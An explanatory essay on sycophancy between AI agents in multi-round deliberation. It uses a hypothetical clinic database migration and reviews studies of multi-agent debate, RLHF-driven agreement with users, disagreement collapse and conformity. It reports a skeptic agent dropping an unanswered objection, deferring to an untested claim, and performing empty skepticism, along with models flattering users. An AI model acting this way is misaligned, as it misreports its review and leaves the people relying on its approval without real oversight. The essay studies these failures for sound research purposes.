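# Sycophancy between a skeptic agent and a design agent in multi-round AI deliberation

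## How a design agent and a skeptic agent critique each other

Sycophancy between AI agents is agreement with another agent for the sake of agreement, at the expense of the assigned task. It does the most damage in setups meant to produce disagreement. In one common setup, a design agent proposes a plan, a system or a study, and a skeptic agent looks for faults in it. The two exchange messages over several rounds, and then a person or another program relies on the result. If the skeptic agent has drifted into agreement, whoever relies on the result gets an approved proposal and cannot easily tell whether the design agent fixed the faults or the skeptic agent just stopped objecting to them.

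### Models, agents and system prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further so that its output reads like a helpful assistant's replies. The model keeps no memory between calls, so anything that should influence a reply has to be in the text it receives for that reply, which engineers call its context.

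The context is a list of messages, each with a role. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that solve mazes in pairs, describes the three roles that most current models recognise. The system message, or system prompt, sets out the model's persona and rules. User messages hold what a user submits, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier output. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists a fourth role, for the results of tools such as a database query.

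An agent is a language model inside software that lets it work through a task in steps. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025), a survey of agents for scientific research, divides an agent into a planner, a memory, a set of actions (such as running code or searching the literature) and a verifier that checks the results. A design agent and a skeptic agent can be identical in all four parts and run on the same model, in which case the skeptic differs only by a paragraph in its system prompt.

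### The loop, step by step

Take a hypothetical clinic that wants to move its appointment records to a new database over a weekend. The design agent writes the migration plan. The plan includes a backup of the old database, but nobody has ever tried to restore the records from it, so the clinic has no tested way back if the new database fails on Sunday night. The skeptic agent names this fault in round one. (A round is one exchange in which each agent reads the other's latest message and replies.)

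| Step | Text in view | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The design agent's system prompt and the clinic's request | The migration plan |
| Critique | The skeptic agent's system prompt, the request and the plan | The objection: no tested way back |
| Revision | The design agent's earlier context plus the objection | A changed plan, or a defence of the old one |
| Second critique | The skeptic agent's earlier context, with its own objection in it, plus the reply | A judgement on whether the fault is still there |
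| Stopping rule | A count of rounds, a verdict or an agreed phrase | Another round, or the end |
| Final report | The last plan, often with the exchange that led to it | The document that the clinic's staff read |

Builders differ on how much of the exchange each agent sees. In *CalBench* (2026), a test of how well models coordinate while guarding private information, each agent accumulates messages in a single thread throughout the game. A skeptic agent set up this way would see its first critique when writing its second, but not how the design agent arrived at its reply. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran committees of two and three models on opinion questions. Every member wrote a reply, a label for how far it agreed, and its current position, but the other members received only the reply.

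The exchange between the two agents needs a stopping rule. Qian's committees ran for a fixed number of turns. The maze-solving pairs of Davidson and colleagues stopped at a completion phrase or after 50 turns. The agents described in the survey by Ren and colleagues continue until the verifier confirms that the output is good enough. If a clinic copied this rule, the loop would end as soon as the skeptic agent approved the plan.

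If deliberation stops as soon as the skeptic agent approves, a single unjustified approval ends it, while an objection only leads to another round. Suppose the design agent never fixes the fault, and in each round the skeptic agent has a 10% chance of giving way without good reason, independently of the other rounds. The chance that it has approved the bad plan by the end of round *n* is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 41% after five rounds. The 10% is illustrative, and real rounds are unlikely to be independent. Still, if the number of rounds were fixed at five, a skeptic agent that gave way in round two could correct itself in the remaining three, which stopping on approval would prevent.

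### The partner's words arrive as a user's

The context has an obvious place for an agent's instructions and its own earlier output, but not for its partner's messages. Davidson and colleagues explain that some widely used interfaces accept only one system message, and many do not support consecutive assistant messages or a conversation that opens with one. The simplest option is therefore to put the partner's messages in the user role, as if a user had typed them, and they tend to end up there. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers train models to behave in a particular way toward users, and that this makes some models too agreeable.

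They consider two other formats. A builder can paste the whole exchange into one user message as a transcript, which may reduce the agreeableness but looks unlike the back-and-forth that models train on. For their own experiments they chose labels, which identify the source but still leave the other agent's words in a user message. The system prompt explained that the user would pass on messages from another agent, and a tag at the start of each message gave its source.

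Other recent test-beds follow the same pattern. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the system message holds an agent's role and private information, and a new user message each round contains the task instruction and the peers' latest messages. In one set-up in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), three agents share a system prompt that calls each of them a helpful AI assistant, and the user prompt contains the earlier answers and a request to review them. *CalBench* also delivers peers' messages in the user role.

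When the design agent replies that the backup takes care of the problem, the skeptic agent probably receives that reply as a user message, the form in which a customer's wishes normally arrive. Whether this format makes the skeptic agent give way is still an open question. The research that Davidson and colleagues cite for their warning concerns behaviour toward users.

### Why people build such pairs

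A model is often a poor critic of its own work. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) calls this problem "degeneration of thought". Once a model has become confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about how many times a small circle turns when it rolls once around a circle of three times its radius. The answer is four, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. The model that reviewed its own work confirmed its wrong answer of three. When agents debated the puzzle, the one on the negative side argued for four, and the judge sided with it.

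That negative side is a close precursor of today's skeptic agent. It was prompted to disagree with the affirmative side's points and give reasons. A third model, the judge, decided after each round whether the debate had produced a correct solution. If the rounds ran out, it extracted an answer from the transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions with a built-in trap, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% without debate.

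*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, describes a version of debate without assigned sides. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each receives the others' answers and is asked to update its own. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic expressions rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%. A majority vote among agents reached only 69.0%, so the extra attempts alone do not seem to explain the gain.

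Multi-agent debate, as such exchanges are now called, goes back to these two papers. Du and colleagues already noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be a cause. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

The early gains have not held up everywhere. Qian points to several later evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated independent samples from a model. Most of this work uses tasks with a reference answer, which a migration plan lacks, so neither the successes nor the failures necessarily apply to it.

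An older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), uses debate for a different purpose, to help people supervise AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) builds on this proposal, with debate as a training method meant to keep an AI research agent honest.

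In the zero-sum game, a debater gains nothing by conceding a point it could win. A design agent and a skeptic agent usually work together instead, exchanging and revising messages to improve a joint product, much as the agents of Du and colleagues do. The skeptic agent is not penalized for giving in, yet the clinic's manager may well treat its approval as supervision.

### Sycophancy toward users and its source in training

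Researchers first described sycophancy in conversations with people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the word for responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. They found this behaviour in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the human judgements behind the training, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

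Such judgements enter the model in two steps. Human raters compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the adjustment increases agreement with a user's false belief. For a small adjustment their result comes down to

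$$\text{change in agreement rate} \approx \beta \; p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here *p* is the share of responses that already agree with the false belief, β is the strength of the adjustment, and the bracket is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting the user. Only the bracket determines the sign. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), the adjustment has little effect on a model that almost never endorses the error.

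Shapira and colleagues tested how often the bracket is positive. They took questions in which the user states or implies a mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they then picked the highest-scoring response from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

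It is less clear than it was in 2023 how much of this comes from raters liking agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. They found that raters in three collections of human comparisons more often preferred the more validating response, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and that this preference was often largest where the user was right. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, raters in one collection favoured validation by 23.4 points, while raters in another slightly disfavoured it. A general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation, because the preference seems to depend a good deal on who is rating and what they think they are rating.

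Sycophancy persists in current models. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that context from a user made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, though it raised agreement in the other models tested. Developers also have a commercial reason to be cautious about training models to agree less, since participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) trusted the sycophantic model more.

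All of this concerns a model facing a person. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) extends sycophancy to pairs and groups of models, where an agent is sycophantic if it puts harmony ahead of its assigned role. The paper links this behavior to disagreement collapse, a dispute that starts with one agent right but doesn't end with all of them right.

### Three ways the exchange goes wrong

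In a good outcome, the design agent responds to the objection by adding a rehearsal on Thursday, when the staff will restore the backup to a spare machine and time it. It also has them set an hour on Sunday after which they will go back to the old database. The skeptic agent then drops its objection. It is right to agree with the design agent now, because the plan has changed in the way the objection required.

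The skeptic agent may instead withdraw a sound objection that the design agent hasn't answered. For example, the design agent thanks it for a thoughtful point, mentions that the clinic wants to finish by Monday, and sends back the same plan. The skeptic agent replies that the plan now looks solid. A reader comparing the two messages can see that neither contains an argument against the objection.

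Deference to a confident reply is harder to spot because the skeptic agent drops its objection only after hearing something that resembles an argument. For example, the design agent writes that moves of this size are routine and that going back would take under ten minutes. Nobody has timed it, but the skeptic agent treats the figure as settled and moves on to smaller matters. Deferring is sometimes correct because the other agent really does know more, so deference alone is weak evidence of sycophancy. The skeptic agent's mistake is accepting an assertion after it had asked for a test.

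The skeptic agent can also never give way and still achieve nothing. In every round it writes that the way back "remains a concern" and recommends careful monitoring, and the design agent acknowledges the concern. The final report then lists it under risks the agents discussed. This is performed skepticism, which is criticism that looks like disagreement but has no real content or no effect on either agent's position or on the design. Anyone counting objections would think this skeptic agent was a firm critic, but the plan the staff carry out on Friday evening is word for word the plan from round one.

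## How disagreement disappears over the rounds

Researchers have mostly studied the loss of disagreement on exam questions, where a program can check which agents had the right answer before and after the debate.

### Counting the disputes that end badly

Yao and colleagues track sycophancy between agents by classifying the group into one of four states. The agents are in positive agreement if they all give the right answer, and in negative agreement if they all give the same wrong one. They are in positive disagreement if their answers differ and at least one is right, and in negative disagreement if all the differing answers are wrong.

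The disagreement collapse rate (DCR) concerns disputes that start in positive disagreement, where the group already has what it needs to get the question right:

$$\text{DCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{disputes that go from positive disagreement to positive agreement}}{\text{disputes that start in positive disagreement}}$$

The negative agreement rate (NAR) follows a single agent:

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{\text{disputes in which the agent starts right and abandons its answer}}{\text{disputes in which the agent starts right}}$$

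The sycophancy score (SS) is a rating. GPT-5-mini, a language model outside the debate, reads the dialogue and gives the agent a number *s* from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Over *n* dialogues the agent's score is the average:

$$\text{SS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k$$

Suppose two agents have 100 disputes in which exactly one of them is right. Of these, 45 end with both agents right, 35 with both wrong, and 20 with the two still disagreeing. The collapse rate is 55%, although only 35 disputes ended with both agents wrong. If the agent that was right never changed its answer in the 20 unresolved disputes, the negative agreement rate is 35%.

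In some of those 20 disputes, the skeptic agent may have done exactly what the clinic wants, keeping its correct answer through several rounds of confident replies while its partner never changed position. The collapse rate counts this as a failure. Two agents that ignored each other would have a collapse rate of 100% and a negative agreement rate of zero, while a pair that settled every dispute by tossing a coin would score 50% on both. So a high collapse rate on its own doesn't show that either agent gave in.

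### What Yao and colleagues found

The experiment used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, in teams of two or three agents. Each team debated questions from MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) for five rounds. Some teams had a judge that picked one agent's answer, but no team had an agent whose job was to object. The prompt presented the other agents' solutions "as additional advice" and limited each explanation to 100 words.

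Without a judge, the two same-model pairs had collapse rates of 62.67% and 62.14% on MMLU-Pro. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was 81.71% for two copies of Qwen and 86.36% for two copies of Llama. Both agents therefore ended on the right answer in about 38% of disputes on MMLU-Pro and in fewer than one in five on CommonsenseQA.

These disputes arise on a minority of the questions. According to an appendix, the failures make up approximately 10% of instances on MMLU-Pro. This is consistent with a collapse rate of 62% only if the 10% is a share of all questions, which would mean that about one question in six began with one agent right and the other wrong. A pair can therefore lose most of its useful disputes and still have respectable accuracy.

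Adding a judge on CommonsenseQA raised accuracy from 83.62% to 86.65% for the two Qwens and from 81.00% to 86.49% for a Qwen paired with a Llama. The collapse rate fell by more, from 81.71% to 41.27% for the first pair and from 80.41% to 35.51% for the second. Part of that fall occurs because a judge has to choose an answer, so a dispute can no longer end unresolved. Some cases that would count as collapse without a judge therefore become correct verdicts even if no agent changes its answer.

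According to the paper's discussion of its results, debates without a judge can beat a single model, though they remain prone to collapse. The abstract's claim that sycophancy leads to lower accuracy than a single model achieves alone can therefore hold for at most some of the teams.

### Troublemakers and peacemakers

Yao and colleagues also varied how agreeable the agents were. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" told to put accuracy first even if it meant disagreeing to a "peacemaker" told mainly to please the other agents. Agents could also run with no special prompt, which made nine options per agent and therefore 45 combinations for two copies of one model and 81 for a pair of different models.

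The least accurate teams were usually very agreeable, but the effect was small. Across all 45 combinations, accuracy for two Qwen models on CommonsenseQA ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%, with the lowest value for two peacemakers. The mixed pair's accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%. The largest gap was 5.9 points, for a mixed pair on MMLU-Pro. Picking the best of dozens of combinations after seeing the results also makes the gain look bigger than it would be on new questions.

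The paper recommends mixing troublemakers with peacemakers. This combination worked best for a team of three on CommonsenseQA, but the mixed pair did best on the same test with two troublemakers. Softening a skeptic agent on this evidence would be premature, particularly since none of these agents had a design to criticize.

### Is the lost answer a sign of sycophancy?

Yao and colleagues connect collapse with sycophancy by comparing the negative agreement rate with the sycophancy score across all the CommonsenseQA settings. The two have a correlation of 0.902, which they take to mean that agents abandon right answers through superficial agreement rather than their own reasoning.

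The two measures overlap, which weakens the correlation as evidence. The prompt for GPT-5-mini defines sycophancy partly as changing a response to match other agents without independent reasoning, and includes an instruction to look for signs of such changes. The negative agreement rate also counts changes, but only those away from a right answer. An agent that often switches will therefore tend to score high on both measures, regardless of why it switches.

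A better test would look at agents that switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a good argument. If GPT-5-mini gave them low sycophancy scores, the rating would be measuring more than whether an agent changed its answer. For judges, the correlation between sycophancy score and collapse rate was lower, at 0.639. Neither correlation rules out that an agent would have changed its answer without reading anyone else's.

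### Right answers lost, wrong answers repaired

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a single model and with a majority vote. Three agents answered 100 questions from each of three tests, debated for two rounds and then voted. The researchers ran the whole procedure five times. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for teams made of copies of one model. Each cell lists the figures for one agent alone, a vote among three agents before debate, and a vote after debate.

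| Model | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 / 75.6 / 74.8 | 82.6 / 81.4 / 82.2 | 93.2 / 94.0 / 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 / 63.0 / 58.6 | 55.6 / 61.6 / 57.8 | 76.4 / 87.6 / 84.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 / 44.4 / 39.4 | 34.0 / 33.6 / 24.4 | 34.2 / 43.6 / 46.4 |

The team of Llama agents scored higher after debate than a single Llama on all three tests, but voting without any discussion did better still, so whether debate seems to help depends on the baseline. The Mistral team fell to 24.4% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

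Wynn and colleagues also ran seven mixed teams. With those included, accuracy was lower after debate than in the vote before it in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the largest, a drop of 12.0 points on MMLU for one Llama with two Mistrals, is not. Results were best in mathematics, where six of ten teams improved. This may be because an agent can check a calculation, but has little to support the right answer to a question like the one in CommonsenseQA that asks whether a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" or "falling apart".

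More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. In a team of two, a skeptic agent that disagrees is always alone in its answer. But being alone may also be a sign that the question was hard and the agent was unsure to begin with, so social pressure may not be the whole explanation.

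Wynn and colleagues tried to counter the effect by telling agents to maximize a payoff they would receive only for correct answers. The prompt didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

These were small models from 2024 or earlier. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, also tested newer models, and their results are more favorable to debate. They ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of one model, and recorded whether the majority was right before and after. In 253 debates, a correct majority became wrong, and 251 of these involved open models. They calculated that keeping every open-model panel's first answer would have preserved those 251 correct majorities but lost 804 corrections made through debate, lowering accuracy by 8.48 points.

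How often an agent revises its answer is a poor predictor of whether revising does harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers at nearly the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but Llama panels lost 8.46% of their correct majorities and Sonnet panels lost 2.15%. Models that reason at length before answering still showed both lost majorities and repairs. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, lost majorities fell from 43 of 1,384 to 33 of 1,491, and repairs fell from 78 of 488 to 49 of 402.

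A group can also hold the right answer and fail to use it. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of problems that at least one agent had answered correctly exceeded the share that the vote got right by up to 32.3 percentage points. Chance explains part of such a gap, since at least one of ten agents guessing independently among four options would be right 94% of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two peers, which is more informative about a skeptic agent than the gap is.

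### When the disagreement goes

The studies disagree about which round is the most dangerous. In debates run by Yao and colleagues, sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose from there, and they advise stopping after two or three exchanges. Wynn and colleagues found that agents that had kept a right answer through round one were less able to keep it in round two. But Li and colleagues traced 58.9% of the lost majorities to round one, 18.6% to round two and 22.5% to round three.

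Some of this conflict may come from differences in measurement. A model rating sycophancy has more dialogue to compare against in later rounds, so the same reply can look more like an echo. Counting lost majorities doesn't require a rater, so the finding that they concentrate in early rounds is more convincing, at least for panels of equals. If the same pattern holds for a skeptic agent, its first answer to the design agent's defence is the reply to examine most closely.

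According to *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang), agents that reinforce each other's responses can need more rounds to reach consensus, because none of them engages with the disagreement. Rapid agreement is therefore not a reliable sign of sycophancy, and a long exchange may contain no more criticism than a short one.

Portfolio construction is closer to design work, since there is no single right answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), agents propose investments, criticize each other's proposals and revise them. In one debate with four agents and five rounds, the share held in cash ranged from 10% to 50% at the start and from 55% to 61% at the end. The proposals became similar mostly at the first revision, and prompts against convergence did little.

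The final range lies entirely above the starting range, so the agents all ended up more cautious than any of them had been at first, rather than meeting in the middle. They may have moved toward cash because it attracts the fewest objections, or because it was the better investment. The convergence alone is not enough to tell which.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues point out in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that debates on policy or city planning often have no known right answer, and that consensus, majority votes and scores from a model acting as judge can all miss sycophancy. One alternative is to track the evidence, as Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *The Deliberative Illusion* for 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories.

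GPT-5 first broke the background of each issue into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. It wrote an opening post containing all its facts, then updated its view over three rounds after reading the others' posts. After every round, GPT-5 checked which facts each post still supported and which side it took.

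The measure of survival is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

Almost all the critical facts the agents started with appeared in their opening posts. By the third round, between 21.7% and roughly 72% of them had disappeared from every agent's posts, depending on the model, the kind of issue and which agents could read each other's posts.

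Agents lose some facts just by rewriting their own posts. To separate this from the effect of discussion, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise its posts for three rounds without seeing any other agent. On the news stories, the loss of critical facts was 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 with full discussion. GPT-4.1 had the largest losses of the three models tested and wrote the shortest summaries in a separate check, so a wordier model would probably lose less.

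In one dilemma, a couple has booked a trip abroad for March. The boyfriend's passport expired in May 2018, and he hasn't renewed it despite several reminders and one or two quarrels. The author plans to stop reminding him and, if necessary, go alone. One agent opened with six facts, including the expiry date and the reminders, and argued that the author was wrong. By round two it wrote about boundaries, caretaker roles and good faith without mentioning the passport, and it eventually changed sides.

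That agent's retention score fell to 28.6%, which overstates how much it forgot. It kept two of its six original facts and learned one from the other agents, so the score counts two facts kept out of the seven it held at either point. An agent that kept all six and learned four more would score only 60%. Learning from peers therefore lowers an individual agent's score. It doesn't lower the group score, because the group's starting set already contains every fact.

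Alongside the facts, Wan and colleagues tracked how far the agents' positions differed, using the entropy of their stances:

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log p(\theta)$$

Here *p*(θ) is the share of agents on side θ. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when four agents split two against two, 0.56 when they split three against one, and 0 when they all agree. Entropy fell steadily over the rounds. Good arguments would also lower it, so the worrying result is that the agents agreed more while fewer of the relevant facts remained in their posts.

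The surviving facts were also more general. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly compressed), they averaged 2.73, compared with 2.33 for the facts that disappeared. GPT-5 judged what a reader could reconstruct from all the facts still present anywhere in the group, and rated the result misleading in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. These are one model's judgments, and human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical.

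A system prompt that made agents stubborn kept their positions much further apart but did little to keep facts from dropping out of their messages. A skeptic agent that is told to stand firm, the obvious remedy for giving way, may therefore keep opposing a plan after its messages no longer include its specific reasons.

### Objections that vanish from a design discussion

An objection to the clinic's plan contains the same kind of facts. In round one, the skeptic agent writes that nobody has ever restored the records from the backup. Suppose this becomes "the recovery procedure needs validation" in round two and "the team should manage migration risk" in round three. All three statements are true, but the staff can work out what to do on Thursday only from the first.

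In this sequence of rounds, the skeptic agent never withdrew its objection and the design agent never refuted it. Someone who compared only their final positions might correctly record that the skeptic agent still has reservations, but that would do little to show how the disagreement disappeared.

Such losses were probably more severe in the experiment by Wan and colleagues than they would be here. Their agents saw only the latest posts, so once everyone omitted a fact, no agent could see it. A skeptic agent with its full history can go back to its first critique. But the final report can still omit that critique, and the clinic's staff may read nothing else. The agents in that study also played social media users with opinions on a contested issue, and none had instructions to find faults.

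Revision under criticism can also remove sound material from the design. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examined how current models revise a text over successive rounds of review. In the first round, 37% of the claims the GPT models retracted were ones the study had labelled as supported. In a small sample of claims that disappeared later, about half were lost because the model had turned the paragraph into definitions and statements of scope after a reviewer asked for precision. A design agent could lose the Sunday cut-off hour in the same way, while revising a section to address another objection.

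Tracing an objection therefore means recording how the discussion of it ended. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a study of agents that propose and criticize scientific hypotheses, uses a model to split each critique into separate demands and label whether the reply answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped each one. In the clinic's exchange, a reply that praises the skeptic agent's thoroughness but returns the same plan would count as dropping the demand for a tested restore.

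The label "answered" is less strict. It requires a reason or a stated ground for refusing the demand, and the model is instructed not to judge whether either side is right. If the design agent replies that going back would take under ten minutes, the demand may well count as answered, although nobody has timed it.

*DIAGPaper* (2026) goes further by setting conditions for ending a dispute over an objection. In its system, reviewer agents look for weaknesses in scientific papers and an author agent responds. The exchange ends when the author agent gives a fully valid response with substantial evidence from the paper and the reviewer cannot counter it, or when both agree that the objection is partly valid. It also ends after three rounds if a combined score for validity and evidence is too low. Under these rules, an objection can no longer simply be dropped. However, the author agent provides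 the validity and evidence ratings, and a reviewer that has become too agreeable will offer few counterarguments.

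## Telling persuasion from pressure and from second thoughts

A complete record of how each objection ended doesn't show why the skeptic agent dropped one. It may have found a good argument in the design agent's reply, which is persuasion. It may have adopted the design agent's view because the design agent held it, which is pressure. Or it may have had second thoughts, meaning it would have changed its verdict if simply asked for it again. In all three cases, it can write that the plan now looks solid.

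Only giving in to pressure counts as sycophancy between agents. A skeptic agent that changes its position because of good arguments is working as intended. One that often has second thoughts is unreliable, but shielding it from the design agent wouldn't make it more consistent.

### What people do when the group is wrong

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. In each group, Asch had secretly told all but one student to give the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced a wrong majority accepted its answer in 36.8% of their choices. Because people so rarely erred alone, second thoughts could explain almost none of the yielding.

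Separating pressure from persuasion was harder. In later interviews, some of those who had yielded said they had decided they were wrong and the group was right. Others hadn't wanted to spoil the results, or were hiding what they thought was a defect in themselves. All of them underestimated how often they had gone along with the group. A skeptic agent's own explanation of why it withdrew an objection probably shouldn't count for much either.

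Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) named two kinds of influence. Normative influence leads people to do what others expect of them, while informational influence leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line experiment with variations. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction, out of a possible 24. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.92. When students behind partitions also heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. The prize added no information about the lines, so Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence. But even without the prize, students behind partitions made more errors than people judging alone,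 probably because they took the others' answers as evidence.

Changing your mind because someone else disagrees is often reasonable. Deutsch and Gerard compare it to judging two lines by eye and then learning that a trusted measuring instrument gives a different result. A person might well change their mind in that case, but probably not to gain approval.

It is less clear what normative influence would be in a language model. Training on human approval might produce something like a wish to please, but a model can give the same reply because of that tendency or because it accepts the evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, 2026) applies the distinction to six models and examines whether the two kinds of conformity have different internal representations.

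### Asking again without the peers

Models are much less steady than people judging lines, so an experiment on them needs its own measurement of second thoughts. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro without seeing each other's answers. They examined 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 cases, one for each copy's answer to each question.

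Hao and colleagues ran each case under three conditions, always from the same starting answer. In all three, the agent saw its own previous answer and a request to reconsider. In one condition it saw nothing else, in another it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the full-debate condition it also saw their answers and reasoning.

Agents changed their answers in 36.98% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 46.85% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.56% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Looking only at the last figure could lead someone to overestimate conformity, since agents often changed their answers without seeing anyone else's.

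Hao and colleagues therefore speak of strict conformity only where an agent kept its answer alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers:

$$\text{strict-conformity rate} = \frac{\text{cases kept alone but switched to a peer's answer}}{\text{cases kept alone}} = \frac{960}{3277} = 29.30\%$$

The table sorts all 5,200 cases and shows whether the changes helped.

| What the agent did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
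|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, adopted a peer's on seeing the answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, adopted a peer's on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |
| Other patterns | 143 | – | – | – |

Agents made 2,436 changes when they could see their peers' answers, and 960 of these meet the definition of conformity. Counting every change as conformity would overstate it by a factor of about 2.5.

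Even the 960 probably include some second thoughts. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, so an agent whose answers vary between runs could have kept its answer that time by chance, then changed it in the run with peers for reasons unrelated to them. When Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o identical requests three times on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 22.4% of the pairs of replies disagreed. Repeating the run without peers several times would give a better baseline.

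Still, the peers had an effect. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which an agent had kept its wrong answer when alone. They varied only the answers its four peers appeared to give. The agent ended up right in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Strict conformity isn't the same as normative influence, though. An agent that learns that several equally capable agents chose another answer has some evidence for that answer, even if they gave no argument. Its switch may resemble a person's decision to trust a measuring instrument.

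### Concessions that improve the answer

Counting every concession as sycophancy would include the 349 cases in which a wrong agent adopted a peer's correct answer. These corrections outnumbered the 295 new errors, even though 49.2% of the wrong agents that kept their answer when alone had no correct peer to learn from.

To compare wrong and right agents more fairly, Hao and colleagues included only wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's starting answer. When agents saw their peers' answers, 33.1% of these wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24.4% of right agents switched to a wrong one. When they also saw the reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. An instruction that reduces every kind of peer influence would therefore prevent corrections as well as errors.

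This average is favourable, but the result is worse for agents whose answer no peer shared. Among these, 68.4% of right agents switched to a wrong answer, and 60.1% of wrong agents with a correct peer switched to the right one. After the agents read the reasoning, the figures were 95.9% and 75.8%. The groups are small (98 right agents and 178 wrong ones), and the comparison is a little unfair, since a wrong agent can also switch to another wrong answer.

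A skeptic agent also has no ally in a dispute with a design agent, but it faces only one opponent. Asch's students made errors in 3.6% of their choices when a single person contradicted them, compared with 31.8% when three did. The experiment with five agents doesn't show whether a language model resists a single opponent as well as the students did.

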